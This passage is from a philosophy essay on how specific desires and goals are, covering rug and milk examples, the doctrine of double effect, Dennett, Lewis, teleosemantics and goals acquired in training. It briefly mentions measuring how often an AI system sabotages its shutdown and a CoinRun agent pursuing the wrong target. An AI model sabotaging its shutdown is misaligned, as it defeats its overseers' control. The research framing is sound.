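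Such a test can rule out a content more easily than establish one, because the principle lets us infer a disposition from a desire, but not the reverse. If Millie turns down spoiled milk under the right conditions, her desire isn't for just any milk. But if she happily drinks fresh milk, she may want fresh milk, anything cold, or something to wash down the cookie. A single refusal is also weak evidence about a disposition, since Millie might be distracted or misunderstand the offer. Grant and Phillips-Brown allow for such cases by adding, if necessary, that the principle holds when other things are equal. This makes the principle safer but harder to test, because the experimenter has to know that other things are equal.

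### Two desires for one rug

*Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh 2023) gives a third example. Jamie says he wants a Persian rug, meaning one for his living room, and his mother gives him a Persian wall hanging for his birthday. The paper defends the standard view that a desire for p is satisfied if and only if p is true, and it discusses two defences by David Braun (2015) before offering its own.

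Braun first suggests that people like Jamie say something false but assert something true. He compares them to Sarah, who tells her seminar that she wants everyone to arrive on time. He argues that "everyone" literally covers every person in the universe, so what she says is false, but she uses it to assert something true about her students. Similarly, Jamie would falsely say that he wants a Persian rug, but truly assert that he wants one for his living room.

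Grant and Phillips-Brown test the comparison by asking what speakers would take back if challenged. Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris, tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If someone objected, she would have to admit that she doesn't. Sarah, too, would admit that she doesn't want the whole universe at her seminar. But if someone asks Millie whether she wants milk or fresh milk, she has nothing to take back, because she wants both. She is more like Yannick, who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and truthfully says that he lives in Paris.

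This is good evidence against Braun's suggestion in ordinary cases. Not every coarse report passes the test, either. The player with the bet might well take back "I want to win" if someone asked her about a narrow win.

In his other defence, Braun accepts that Jamie's statement is literally true and attributes two desires to him. Jamie wants a rug for his living room, realises that he can't have one without having a rug, and so also comes to want a rug. The wall hanging satisfies this second desire. Jamie is still unhappy because his desire for a living-room rug is unsatisfied, and observers mistake his unhappiness for evidence that he has no satisfied desire.

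Farokhi Kakesh objects that a person's feelings are a poor guide to whether a desire is satisfied. A fan's team may win the World Cup without the fan ever hearing about it, and a blindfolded person may enjoy what they wrongly believe is chocolate cake. This is true, but it doesn't count against Braun, who mentions Jamie's feelings only to explain why people misjudge the case, not to decide whether the desire is satisfied.

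A more serious problem is that people don't generally want everything their desires require. Nobody can recover from flu without having had it, but a patient who wants to recover doesn't want to have had flu. Braun therefore needs some reason to think that Jamie wants a rug of any kind, besides the fact that Jamie's desire requires one.

If Trina also had a desire for just any tree, she should be at least slightly inclined to accept the free bonsai, but she isn't. Braun could reply that a desire for a means moves people only when the means would serve its end. Someone who wants a key to open a door, for example, loses interest in the key if the door is bricked up. That would be a reason to reject Grant and Phillips-Brown's principle for desires of this kind, and Trina's desire for a tree does look like one. The standard view would survive, but the extra desire would explain nothing Trina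 does that her desire for a tall tree doesn't already explain.

### Which rug did Jamie mean?

Farokhi Kakesh's own defence uses the distinction between *de re* desires, which are about a particular thing, and *de dicto* desires, which anything that fits a description would satisfy. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated it with "I want a sloop", which could mean that the speaker has a certain boat in mind or just wants relief from "slooplessness". Jamie's mother would learn by asking a few questions that he doesn't want just any Persian rug, so the *de dicto* reading of his statement is false. His desire is about a certain type of rug, and the wall hanging isn't one, so he hasn't got what his desire was about. The standard view never implied that he had.

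This works if Jamie has seen a particular rug in a shop. But Fiona can want to catch an edible fish without having any particular fish in mind, and Fara set aside readings that pick out a particular one. Farokhi Kakesh avoids this problem by letting the desire refer to a type of object, such as Persian rugs that fit the living room. The content of Jamie's desire is then more specific than his words, as Fara claimed. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since Fara also thinks a desire is satisfied when its full content comes true.

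To keep both the standard view and the wording of the report, Farokhi Kakesh also has to say that "Jamie has a Persian rug" does not become true when Jamie gets the wall hanging. But if a wall hanging counts as a Persian rug, he does have one, though not the kind he meant.

The same paper rejects the argument about Millie because she doesn't believe that spoiled milk would satisfy her desire. But Grant and Phillips-Brown's argument requires only that she believe she would be drinking milk by drinking it, and she does. The paper also argues that the content of a desire comes first and explains what a person is disposed to do. This may well be so, but an observer can still use dispositions as evidence of the content, just as a doctor can use a symptom as evidence of its cause.

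The exchange with Jamie doesn't fully settle how specific his desire is. He doesn't want a stolen rug, or one that would give his family a fatal skin disease, though he had presumably never thought about the disease. Farokhi Kakesh observes that such questions could go on indefinitely. No report could list all the conditions, and whether they were all settled before anyone asked is a separate question.

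Jamie might also be happy with a rug whose pattern differs from the one he had in mind. Farokhi Kakesh thinks Jamie has usually compromised in such cases, so his original desire is frustrated and a new one is satisfied. Alternatively, he may have been wrong about what he wanted, and the pattern never mattered. An observer could get some evidence by offering him the other pattern before he had any reason to compromise. If he took it but would have paid a little extra for his favourite, the pattern was a preference among acceptable rugs, not a requirement.

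### Seeming to be dead

Philosophers have a different reason to care how specific an intention is. Many of them accept some form of the doctrine of double effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, the doctrine sometimes permits people to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when they would not be allowed to cause it as a means. The good still has to be large enough to justify the harm. In the standard example, a terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy, while a strategic bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill just as many civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine say that only the terror bomber intends the deaths, and that this is why terror bombing is harder to justify.

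In lectures published in 1981, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett challenged this description of the terror bomber. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) summarises his argument. The bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. He can therefore say that he intended only their seeming deaths and foresaw their real ones, much as the strategic bomber did.

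Philippa Foot had noticed the same difficulty in a story about cave explorers. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water is rising behind him, and the others can get out only by blowing him up with dynamite. They might claim that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him to pieces. Foot thought this ridiculous. She suggested that his death is too close to what they are aiming at to count as a separate, unintended result, but she admitted that it would be hard to say how close is close enough, which is the closeness problem. If the problem has no answer, almost anyone who kills as a means can escape the doctrine by describing the plan more carefully.

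### Involving people in a plan

In 1989 Warren Quinn tried to state the doctrine without relying on closeness. In what he calls direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement will further the agent's purpose, and they are harmed at least partly by being involved. In indirect agency, the agent intends nothing of that kind for the victims, or what the agent intends for them doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn thinks that harm to people whose rights the agent violates is harder to justify when it comes from direct agency.

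Bennett's redescription doesn't affect this test. The terror bomber needs his bombs to explode among civilians, whether or not he needs the civilians to die. The strategic bomber needs nothing from the civilians, since his plan would work equally well if the factory stood in an empty field. Quinn's test also covers David Lewis's example of a bomber who knows that distant enemy leaders will believe a city has been destroyed as soon as they see the explosion, an instant before anybody dies. The deaths come too late to be a means, but the bomber has still involved the civilians by exploding bombs over them.

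With this test, the doctrine can no longer explain some of the cases it was traditionally used to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who kills an attacker in self-defence, or a soldier who falls on a grenade to save others, deliberately involves someone in a way that furthers the plan. Quinn's version would therefore count both as direct agency and couldn't explain why they may be permissible. That could be an advantage if other principles explain these cases better.

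Fischer and colleagues argue that the problem of closeness returns once someone asks how involvement has to be connected with harm. In one example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, but Sam is in the way. Jack invents a story about the music at a coffeehouse to send Sam there, knowing that drunk drivers racing on the route will kill him, and they do. Jack counts as a direct agent because he deliberately involved Sam in something that furthered his purpose and led to Sam's death. But Sam's death is of no use to Jack, and Fischer and colleagues think that Jack's motives have the same structure as the strategic bomber's.

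Quinn could tighten the connection by requiring that the harm come from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that served the agent's purpose. Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose, but the drive killed Sam, so Jack would become an indirect agent. The terror bomber could then use the same excuse. The appearance that the civilians were dead served his purpose, and he might have created it with Hollywood special effects. He too would become an indirect agent, which is the result Quinn set out to avoid.

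Quinn could keep the looser connection and accept that Jack is a direct agent. This isn't absurd, since Jack uses a lie to move Sam where he wants him, and Sam dies as a result, while the strategic bomber doesn't need to do anything to the civilians. Another of Fischer and colleagues' cases is harder to answer. A bomber knows that his plane's final approach will create an optical illusion that convinces the enemy that the city is gone. Once the approach begins, he can't stop the bombs from falling. Since the illusion alone convinces the enemy, he doesn't need to involve the civilians in anything, and Quinn has to count him as an indirect agent. It is hard to believe that these killings are easier to justify than those by Lewis's bomber, who relies on a flash an instant later.

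The wording of Quinn's test causes a further problem, but one that is easier to repair. Suppose someone sends an unwitting Mary to carry a bomb away from some valuable books. It explodes and kills her, and the books survive. Under the test, this is direct agency. In a second version, the plan is for Mary to put the books in a steel case, which would probably also get her killed, but she forgets and carries the bomb away instead. What the planner intended for her never happened, so it can't have contributed to her death, and the agency becomes indirect. Fischer and colleagues object that Mary's mistake shouldn't make the planner's action easier to justify. A version of the test based on what the planner expected the plan to do to Mary could avoid this result, but it wouldn't help with the optical illusion.

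### Is closeness good enough?

Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, answers Bennett more directly. The bomber may need only a convincing scene of slaughter, but he has to produce it somehow. He could have used holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill people, so killing them is his means of producing the scene, and he intends it.

This answer is right about a bomber who thinks of killing as his method. But a bomber as careful as Foot's cave explorers could make the same excuse about the appearance of death. He could say that the explosion tears bodies apart, that torn bodies look dead, and that the deaths are another effect of the same explosion. If he plans this way, killing people is no more his means of making them look dead than it was his means of getting the surrender.

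Delaney also discusses a case by Mark Johnston in which the deaths clearly don't help bring about the enemy's surrender. Enemy leaders sit in an impregnable fortress with screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets, and they will surrender when they see that this has happened. The detonations alone produce the surrender, because the deaths don't change what the leaders see.

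One could condemn this bombing by adopting a special rule that people intend whatever they pretend to bring about, if they foresee that the pretence will make it real. Delaney rejects the rule because it changes the meaning of "intend" in order to reach a moral verdict chosen in advance. The doctrine is supposed to explain why some killings are worse than others, so its account of what people intend can't depend on a prior judgment about which killings are worse.

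Delaney argues instead that closeness is already part of the ordinary concept of intention. An intention to set off nuclear weapons over a city might be one part of a complex intention that also includes killing its inhabitants. Or these might be two intentions, where no rational person could have one without the other. Either way, Johnston's bomber intends the deaths. This account is narrower than the view that people intend every consequence they have seriously considered, which would also make the strategic bomber an intentional killer.

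It is hard to say what makes two effects close. Certainty can't be the standard, because Delaney assumes the strategic bomber knows there is practically no chance of sparing the civilians. Delaney relies on "felt closeness" but supports it only with reservations, because it is vague and, Delaney reports, nobody has found a precise standard to replace it.

How close two effects feel may also depend on people's moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe which found that moral judgements can influence whether people call a result intended or a side effect. If moral judgements also influence how close effects feel, the circularity that Delaney wanted to avoid would return unnoticed. Delaney's account is believable for Johnston's bomber, but it can't settle cases where people disagree about how close two effects feel.

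### More detail, opposite conclusions

Fara and Bennett both describe outcomes in more detail. Fara divides catching a fish into catching an edible one and catching a poisoned one. Only the edible one satisfies Fiona, so her goal is more specific than her words suggest. Bennett divides outcomes in which civilians seem dead by whether they are dead or secretly alive. The bomber's plan succeeds either way, so his goal is less specific than killing people where the enemy can see it.

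Fiona can say that she wants an edible fish and still say that she wants a fish, because an edible fish is always a fish. The bomber offers his more careful description to deny that he intended to kill anybody. He can try this because people can seem dead without being dead. The explosion connects the seeming deaths with the real ones, and the dispute over closeness is about whether a connection of that kind can extend an intention from one to the other.

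Grant and Phillips-Brown's test helps with only part of this dispute. Suppose someone offers the terror bomber a hologram that would frighten the enemy just as much, at no extra cost or risk. If he would use it, he has no desire that requires real deaths, and Bennett is right about what he wants. But the strategic bomber would also accept a bomb that destroyed the factory and harmed nobody, so willingness to accept a harmless substitute doesn't distinguish the two men.

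If the civilians were moved to another town, the terror bomber would have to change his target, while the strategic bomber would still attack the factory. Johnston's bomber might also keep his target, as long as the enemy didn't know about the move, because the screens would show the same detonation over the empty city.

Delaney concludes that a person can directly intend a harm without desiring it in any ordinary sense. If so, the bomber can intend to kill even if his desire would be satisfied by people only seeming to die. Offering him other ways to end the war would show which outcomes he would accept, but not whether the plan he adopted included killing.

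## Is there a fact about which goal an agent has?

Bennett and Delaney disagree about what the terror bomber intends, but both assume that he intends something definite. Rajcic and Søgaard start from Dennett's account of beliefs and desires and conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. On their view, if an observer is still unsure of a tennis player's goal after she has won by seven games, the doubt may not come from a lack of evidence, because there may be nothing more to find out.

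### Attributing goals in order to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional stance, a strategy that people use on one another all the time. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. On Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail. Interpretivism about goals is the corresponding view that having a goal consists in having behaviour that is well explained and predicted by attributing that goal.

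Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether someone has a certain belief is like whether they have a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can guess at. On the other, it is like whether they have style, and the answer depends on what the questioner is interested in. Dennett accepts part of each. He holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who predicts behavior by attributing beliefs and desires can detect it, and only the success of that strategy can confirm it.

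Rajcic and Søgaard draw a more sceptical conclusion from the intentional stance. Several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They infer that a measure of goal-directedness can't reveal an underlying property of the system, only how well the system fits the observer's chosen framework.

The measure is still objective, because people choose which goals to score but not what scores those goals get. A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 gets a MEG score of 0.19 for wanting cheese, whoever does the calculation.

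Dennett rejected the idea that belief is "in the eye of the beholder", the phrase Rajcic and Søgaard use in their title. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. If humans had beliefs only from the point of view of observers less intelligent than the Martians, belief would be in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing real patterns in human behaviour.

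Dennett's *Real Patterns* gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. In principle, a huge arrangement of cells could play chess. To predict its next move from the rules, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict the move just by looking for a good one. Nobody has to use this shortcut, but it is a fact about the arrangement that the shortcut works.

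Rajcic and Søgaard are right that two goals can predict equally well in one context. In a grid where all the cheese is mozzarella, "wants cheese" and "wants mozzarella" lead to the same predictions. But someone who attributes a goal usually means it to apply in other situations too. A mouse that wants only mozzarella will leave cheddar alone. The tie in the all-mozzarella grid shows that the observer needs a better test, not that both attributions are correct.

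*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that an attributed goal should unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different sensory inputs, and its chemistry is unlikely to show what these have in common. A thermostat presumably fails the condition, because one mechanism explains everything it does. The condition can also help determine how specific a goal to attribute. If a mouse digs, climbs and swims to reach mozzarella but ignores cheddar, "wants mozzarella" groups its behaviour correctly. If it goes to the same trouble for cheddar, only "wants cheese" covers all of its behaviour. But if mozzarella is the only cheese the mouse has ever encountered, both goals group the same behaviour, and the condition gives no reason to prefer either.

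### Two interpreters and one player

Dennett thinks that some ties between rival interpretations are permanent. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison fits two wordings of one goal, such as eating out less and cooking at home more, but not a coarser and a finer goal, because those rank outcomes differently and so can lead to different predictions.

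Dennett also finds the comparison flawed. He describes two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different bets about what she will do. Each wins some of these bets, and the wins may follow no pattern that would help either of them predict her better. Dennett concludes that there may then be no basis for calling one interpretation closer to the truth.

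Suppose Brown thinks a tennis player wants to win and Jones thinks she wants to win by a wide margin. They watch her play 100 matches with the odds of the second invented match, where Brown predicts the steady plan and Jones the risky one. Each is right 50 times. There may still be a fact about her goal. If she values a narrow win at 0.6 of a wide one, both plans are worth 0.56 to her, so she may well choose each of them half the time. Making the risky plan slightly worse should then make her choose the steady plan in every match.

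Brown and Jones would be in the position Dennett describes only if her choices split evenly whenever their predictions differed, whatever the exact odds, and nothing else explained the split. Even then, they would agree that she prefers a wide win to a defeat. They would disagree about how much she values a narrow win, and there would be no fact about who was right.

*Patterns, noise, and Beliefs* (2019) draws a milder conclusion from Dennett's argument. It proposes that a report of a belief describes the belief without giving its exact content, much as Fara proposed for reports of desires. Several descriptions can then be true of the same belief, though some may be misleading in a given context. If this also holds for goals, "she wants to win" and "she wants to win well" may describe one state that is more detailed than either. The first description might still mislead someone betting on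 the margin of victory.

### Watching agents in simulations

Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers observe AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, instead of trying to detect specific goals. The researchers would vary the constraints and record features of behaviour such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without having to assume that the systems have intentions. Rajcic and Søgaard compare this to training pilots in a simulator, since it would be irresponsible to find out whether a system is dangerous by deploying it in the real world.

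They acknowledge that the results matter only if the simulation is similar enough to real use. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls doubt about this kind of connection "link uncertainty". People also keep changing how they use AI systems, so researchers would have to predict future uses to keep their simulations relevant.

For some purposes, this avoids the demarcation problem. Researchers who want to know how often a system sabotages its shutdown can count the cases without deciding whether it wants to survive or to finish its task. But to measure persistence, they have to say what the system is persisting in. Suppose a tennis player is ahead after an hour and then stops trying. She hasn't persisted in trying to win, but if her goal was to win within the hour, she may have persisted for as long as that was possible. Researchers have to decide how finely to specify her goal before they can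 score her persistence.

They also have to choose what to simulate. If no simulated match lasts more than an hour, a player who wants any win and a player who wants a quick one may behave identically. Predicting what they will do in longer matches requires an assumption about what stays the same outside the simulation, and identifying the goal was supposed to provide that assumption. The demarcation problem therefore recurs in the design of the simulation. Varied simulations would still be useful, because they are more likely to include tests that separate the goals.

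Arghal and colleagues added probes to make up for the weaknesses of behavioural measures, but they accept, citing Amin and Singh, that behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent would have to see everything relevant, choose optimally and generalise perfectly, and the observer would have to be able to design the agent's environments. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. This is a reason to doubt that observers can find a model's goal by watching it, but not a reason to doubt that it has one.

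### What would the player give up?

Another answer is that an agent's dispositions determine which goal it has. The player wants a wide win if she would accept a lower chance of winning to make a wide win more likely. This can be true even if she never has to choose, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it. Grant and Phillips-Brown's argument about Millie and Trina relied on a similar link between desires and dispositions.

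A player who uses the margin only to break ties does care about it, even though she wouldn't give up any chance of winning for a larger one. Other players would give up a little or a lot, so a full description of a player's goal includes the rate at which she would trade chance of winning for margin. That rate can change over time, as KataGo's does during a game.

Sometimes the agent has no settled disposition. A player may never have thought about margins, and whether she took the risky plan might depend on her mood or on how her coach described it. If she reliably prefers any win to a defeat, we can reasonably say she wants to win. There may not yet be a fact about whether she would give something up for a wider margin.

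Asking a player exactly what she wants might give her a more specific goal than she had before. Dennett gives the example of a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. People often have to state a desire more precisely than they feel it, and they then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they asked for. In the same way, a player who has to name the smallest winning margin she would be happy with may say "three games" and then play for three. The interviewer would be wrong to conclude that this had been her goal all along.

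Unlike the player, a trained neural network with fixed weights has some response to every input it can receive. But its responses to unfamiliar inputs may not amount to a goal. A language model playing tennis in a simulation might take a gamble when the prompt mentions "a big win" and refuse the same gamble when the prompt mentions "six games". Even if we knew exactly what the model would do in every case, there might still be no fact about how much it values the margin of victory.

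Complete and consistent dispositions may not be enough to settle which goal an agent has, either. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, an observer who knows everything a person would do still can't separate the person's preferences from their way of planning. David Lewis gave another reason to look beyond dispositions.

### Do some goals win by default?

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, describes an interpretation of a person as a pair of functions, C and V. C gives a probability to each possible world (a complete way things might be), and V gives each world a number for how desirable it is. An interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the person receives, C and V rank what the person then does at least as high as any alternative.

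Lewis next groups together worlds in which the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way. Fit depends only on each group's total probability and average desirability. So moving desirability between worlds in the same group doesn't change fit, as long as the average stays the same.

Suppose the number of ants under a tennis court has no effect on anything a player sees or does, and that even and odd numbers are equally likely. In one interpretation of her goal, every win is worth 1. In another, a win is worth 2 if the number of ants is even and 0 if it is odd. Both fit her behavior perfectly, since a win is worth 1 on average in each, although the second gives her an absurdly specific goal. An experimenter can't rule out the second by telling her the number of ants, because it could value all wins equally in worlds where she is told.

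This result is stronger than the earlier one about three players who valued wide and narrow wins differently but played alike. A tournament with a different share of wide wins would have distinguished those players, but no evidence or behaviour can distinguish these two interpretations.

Lewis concludes that something besides fit must determine what people believe and want. He adds principles of charity, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the person's life. They also favour contents that involve more natural properties, roughly those that mark real similarities between things. For example, they favour interpreting a person as wanting a long life over interpreting them as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

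A simplicity prior helps an observer guess which goal an agent has. Lewis's principle is meant to do more, because he holds that being natural enough is part of what makes something the content of a desire. If two goals fit the player equally well and one is clearly more natural, then on his view that one is her goal, and no further fact about her could prove this wrong.

Lewis uses this to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke about what makes it true that someone doing arithmetic intends to add and not to "quadd". Quadding gives the same results as adding for small numbers, but the answer is always 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain limit. The person's dispositions may not settle which she intends, because she might just give up when faced with enormous numbers. Lewis answers that she intends to add by default, because quadding is less natural and nothing about her favours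 it. She could intend to quadd, but she would have to do something to show it, such as deciding to take it up to tease philosophers.

A player who has never considered what she would want in a three-day match would want to win that one too. Describing her goal as "win, unless the match lasts three days" requires a justification that describing it as "win" does not.

The coarser goal isn't always the default, though. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* illustrates Lewis's idea by noting that he would consider being negatively charged much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. The second property is coarser, because everything with the first also has the second. Similarly, "cheese" is more natural than both "cheese or lemons" and "cheese until New Year". If a mouse has only ever come across cheese, Lewis's principle rules out "cheese or lemons" as too coarse and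 "cheese until New Year" as too fine.

Naturalness is less useful for choosing between cheese and mozzarella. As *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015) explains, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, such as charge and mass. Nobody can define cheese in those terms. If somebody could, the definition might be longer than the one for mozzarella, because it would have to cover a greater variety of foods. Winning and winning by three games are just as hard to compare.

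The same paper finds implausible commitments in Lewis's own use of naturalness and considers alternatives. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to rebuild several of Lewis's theories without perfectly natural properties. Philosophers also disagree about what Lewis meant, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* gives four arguments against the orthodox interpretation. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers have enthusiastically adopted the idea of naturalness, while others consider it a grave mistake.

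If some properties are more natural than others, whatever anybody thinks, there can be a fact about the player's goal even when her behaviour fits more than one. If "natural" only means natural to us, the default reflects the interpreter's interests, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right about these cases.

### What is the frog's detector for?

Other philosophers look for the missing fact in an agent's past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that derive a representation's content from the functions of the systems that make or use it. These theories usually take a system's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

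The standard example is a frog that snaps at passing flies. Certain cells in its visual system respond both to flies and to pellets from an air gun. Their activity might represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. "Fly" is a finer version of "small, dark, moving thing", at least for the flies that pass a frog. "Food" overlaps with "small, dark, moving thing", but neither is a finer version of the other.

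If the frog's dispositions determined its goal, the pellet would count against "fly" and "food", because the frog snaps at it too. But many people want to say that the frog makes a mistake when it swallows a pellet. A theory based on history can allow for this, since the frog's ancestors didn't survive by eating pellets.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan decides what the signal represents by how the rest of the frog uses it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it got them food, so she concludes that the signal represents frog food. Karen Neander goes by what causes the signal. In toads, the corresponding cells respond to anything with a wormlike shape and movement, whether or not it is prey, so she takes them to represent those visible features. Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that natural selection can't settle which of these answers is right. Where frogs evolved, the flies, the food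 and the small, dark, moving things were mostly the same objects, so frogs that caught one caught the others.

According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, the most common reply is that only one of these properties was the target of selection. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the idea with a toy that sorts balls by letting the smaller ones fall through holes. If all the smallest balls are green, the green balls end up at the bottom because they are small, not because they are green.

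This reply works when only one property is causally relevant, but in the frog's case at least two are. Its ancestors snapped at flies because flies were small, dark and moving, and the snapping fed them because flies were food. Sober's distinction can rule out irrelevant properties, such as being within a mile of a pond, but it doesn't rule out either of these two.

*How Frogs See the World* proposes to test theories of content by whether the contents they assign fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. It argues that Millikan's theory fails because the content it assigns to the frog's perception includes being frog food and leaves out being small, dark and moving. The test is sensible if the aim is to explain why the frog snapped when it did, but an explanation of why frogs have detectors for small, dark, moving things at all would have to mention food.

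One could accept that there is no single answer to the question of which goal an agent has. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that people are reluctant to accept this, even when they disagree about which answer is right. Anyone who did accept it would probably also have to deny that many unconscious states in humans have definite content, which seems to conflict with cognitive science. This is a reason to keep looking for a fact about which goal an agent has, but it doesn't help us find one.

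### Goals from training

A trained AI system has a much better documented history than a frog. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that some kinds of training give a system goals and others don't. The heart has the function of pumping blood, but it isn't an agent and has no goals. Butlin says something similar about AlexNet, a program that classifies pictures. In training, AlexNet received the correct label after each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next.

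DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, received only its score. Its actions affected what it saw next, so it had to learn which ones would lead to points later. To do this, it kept an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that would follow from action a in state s. After each action, it adjusted the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose picking up a key earns nothing but lets the program open a door worth 10 points, which ends the game. If γ is 0.9, then once the program has learned that opening the door is worth 10, its estimate for picking up the key moves towards 9. The program learns to pick up the key because doing so led to a reward. On Butlin's account, a system has goals because it is sensitive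 to later results in this way.

On Butlin's account, whether a system has goals depends on how it acquired its behaviour as well as on what it does now. A program that learned to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples would have no goals, even if it played identically. DQN itself would keep its goals if its developers stopped training it and fixed its weights. Butlin also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

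Suppose two identical copies of a Go program are trained separately. One gets a reward for any win, and the other only for wins by more than ten points. By luck, every win in training is by more than ten points, so the copies receive the same rewards and end up with the same weights. If only the rewards they received matter to what their goals are, they have the same goal, but the training history doesn't settle whether it is the coarser goal of winning or the finer goal of winning by more than ten points. If the rule for giving rewards matters too, they have different goals, although they will behave identically in every future game.

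Including the rule answers a version of Fodor's objection, because the developers wrote down what earned a reward. In CoinRun, it was the coin, not the end of the level. But the trained agent runs past coins to reach the end of the level, so this answer implies that it keeps failing at its own goal. The answer is useful for describing what the training was for, but the agent's dispositions are what help predict where it will go. Butlin presents the account as a way to distinguish agents from other systems, not to describe what a person has in mind or to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit.

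The rule also doesn't determine whether the goal is the coin, the points or the reward itself, a problem much like choosing between the fly and the food. Butlin explains a system's actions by their contribution to greater reward. But a system that wants coins and a system that wants reward could both have learned to collect coins because doing so increased their reward, and they would behave differently if someone offered them reward without a coin.

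In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner objects to basing content on an agent's evolutionary or learning history and proposes a forward-looking theory instead. On a forward-looking account of goals, we might ask how the CoinRun agent would change if it kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere. If it learned to seek the coin, that would be some reason to say the coin had been its goal all along, but it might just have acquired a new goal.

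### Facts within a frame

Abel and colleagues, who described the broken thermostat, think that every answer to such questions depends on a reference frame. They list four conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. The boundary around a person holding a stick, for example, can include the stick or leave it out. To decide whether a system has a goal, an observer has to choose a principle for ruling out empty goals, which fit any behaviour. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary but suggest comparing principles for making them, such as choosing the frame that predicts or explains best.

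*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects in a footnote that this makes agency a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. But a train passenger's speed also depends on the frame of reference, and there is still a fact about her speed in each frame. She may be walking at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and moving at 105 relative to the track. Goals could be like this if observers who chose the same frame had to reach the same answer about which goal an agent has.

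When we compare a coarser goal with a finer one, the frame includes a description of outcomes. If that description includes the margin of victory, there can be a fact about whether the player would give up some chance of winning for a wider win. The question can't be stated if the description mentions only wins and defeats. The two frames are compatible, but the choice between them isn't arbitrary. An observer who knows how much the player values defeats, narrow wins and wide wins can predict her choices in more situations than one who knows only that she prefers winning to losing. Adding the number of ants under the court to the description wouldn't improve any prediction, and it would allow goals that no test could rule out.
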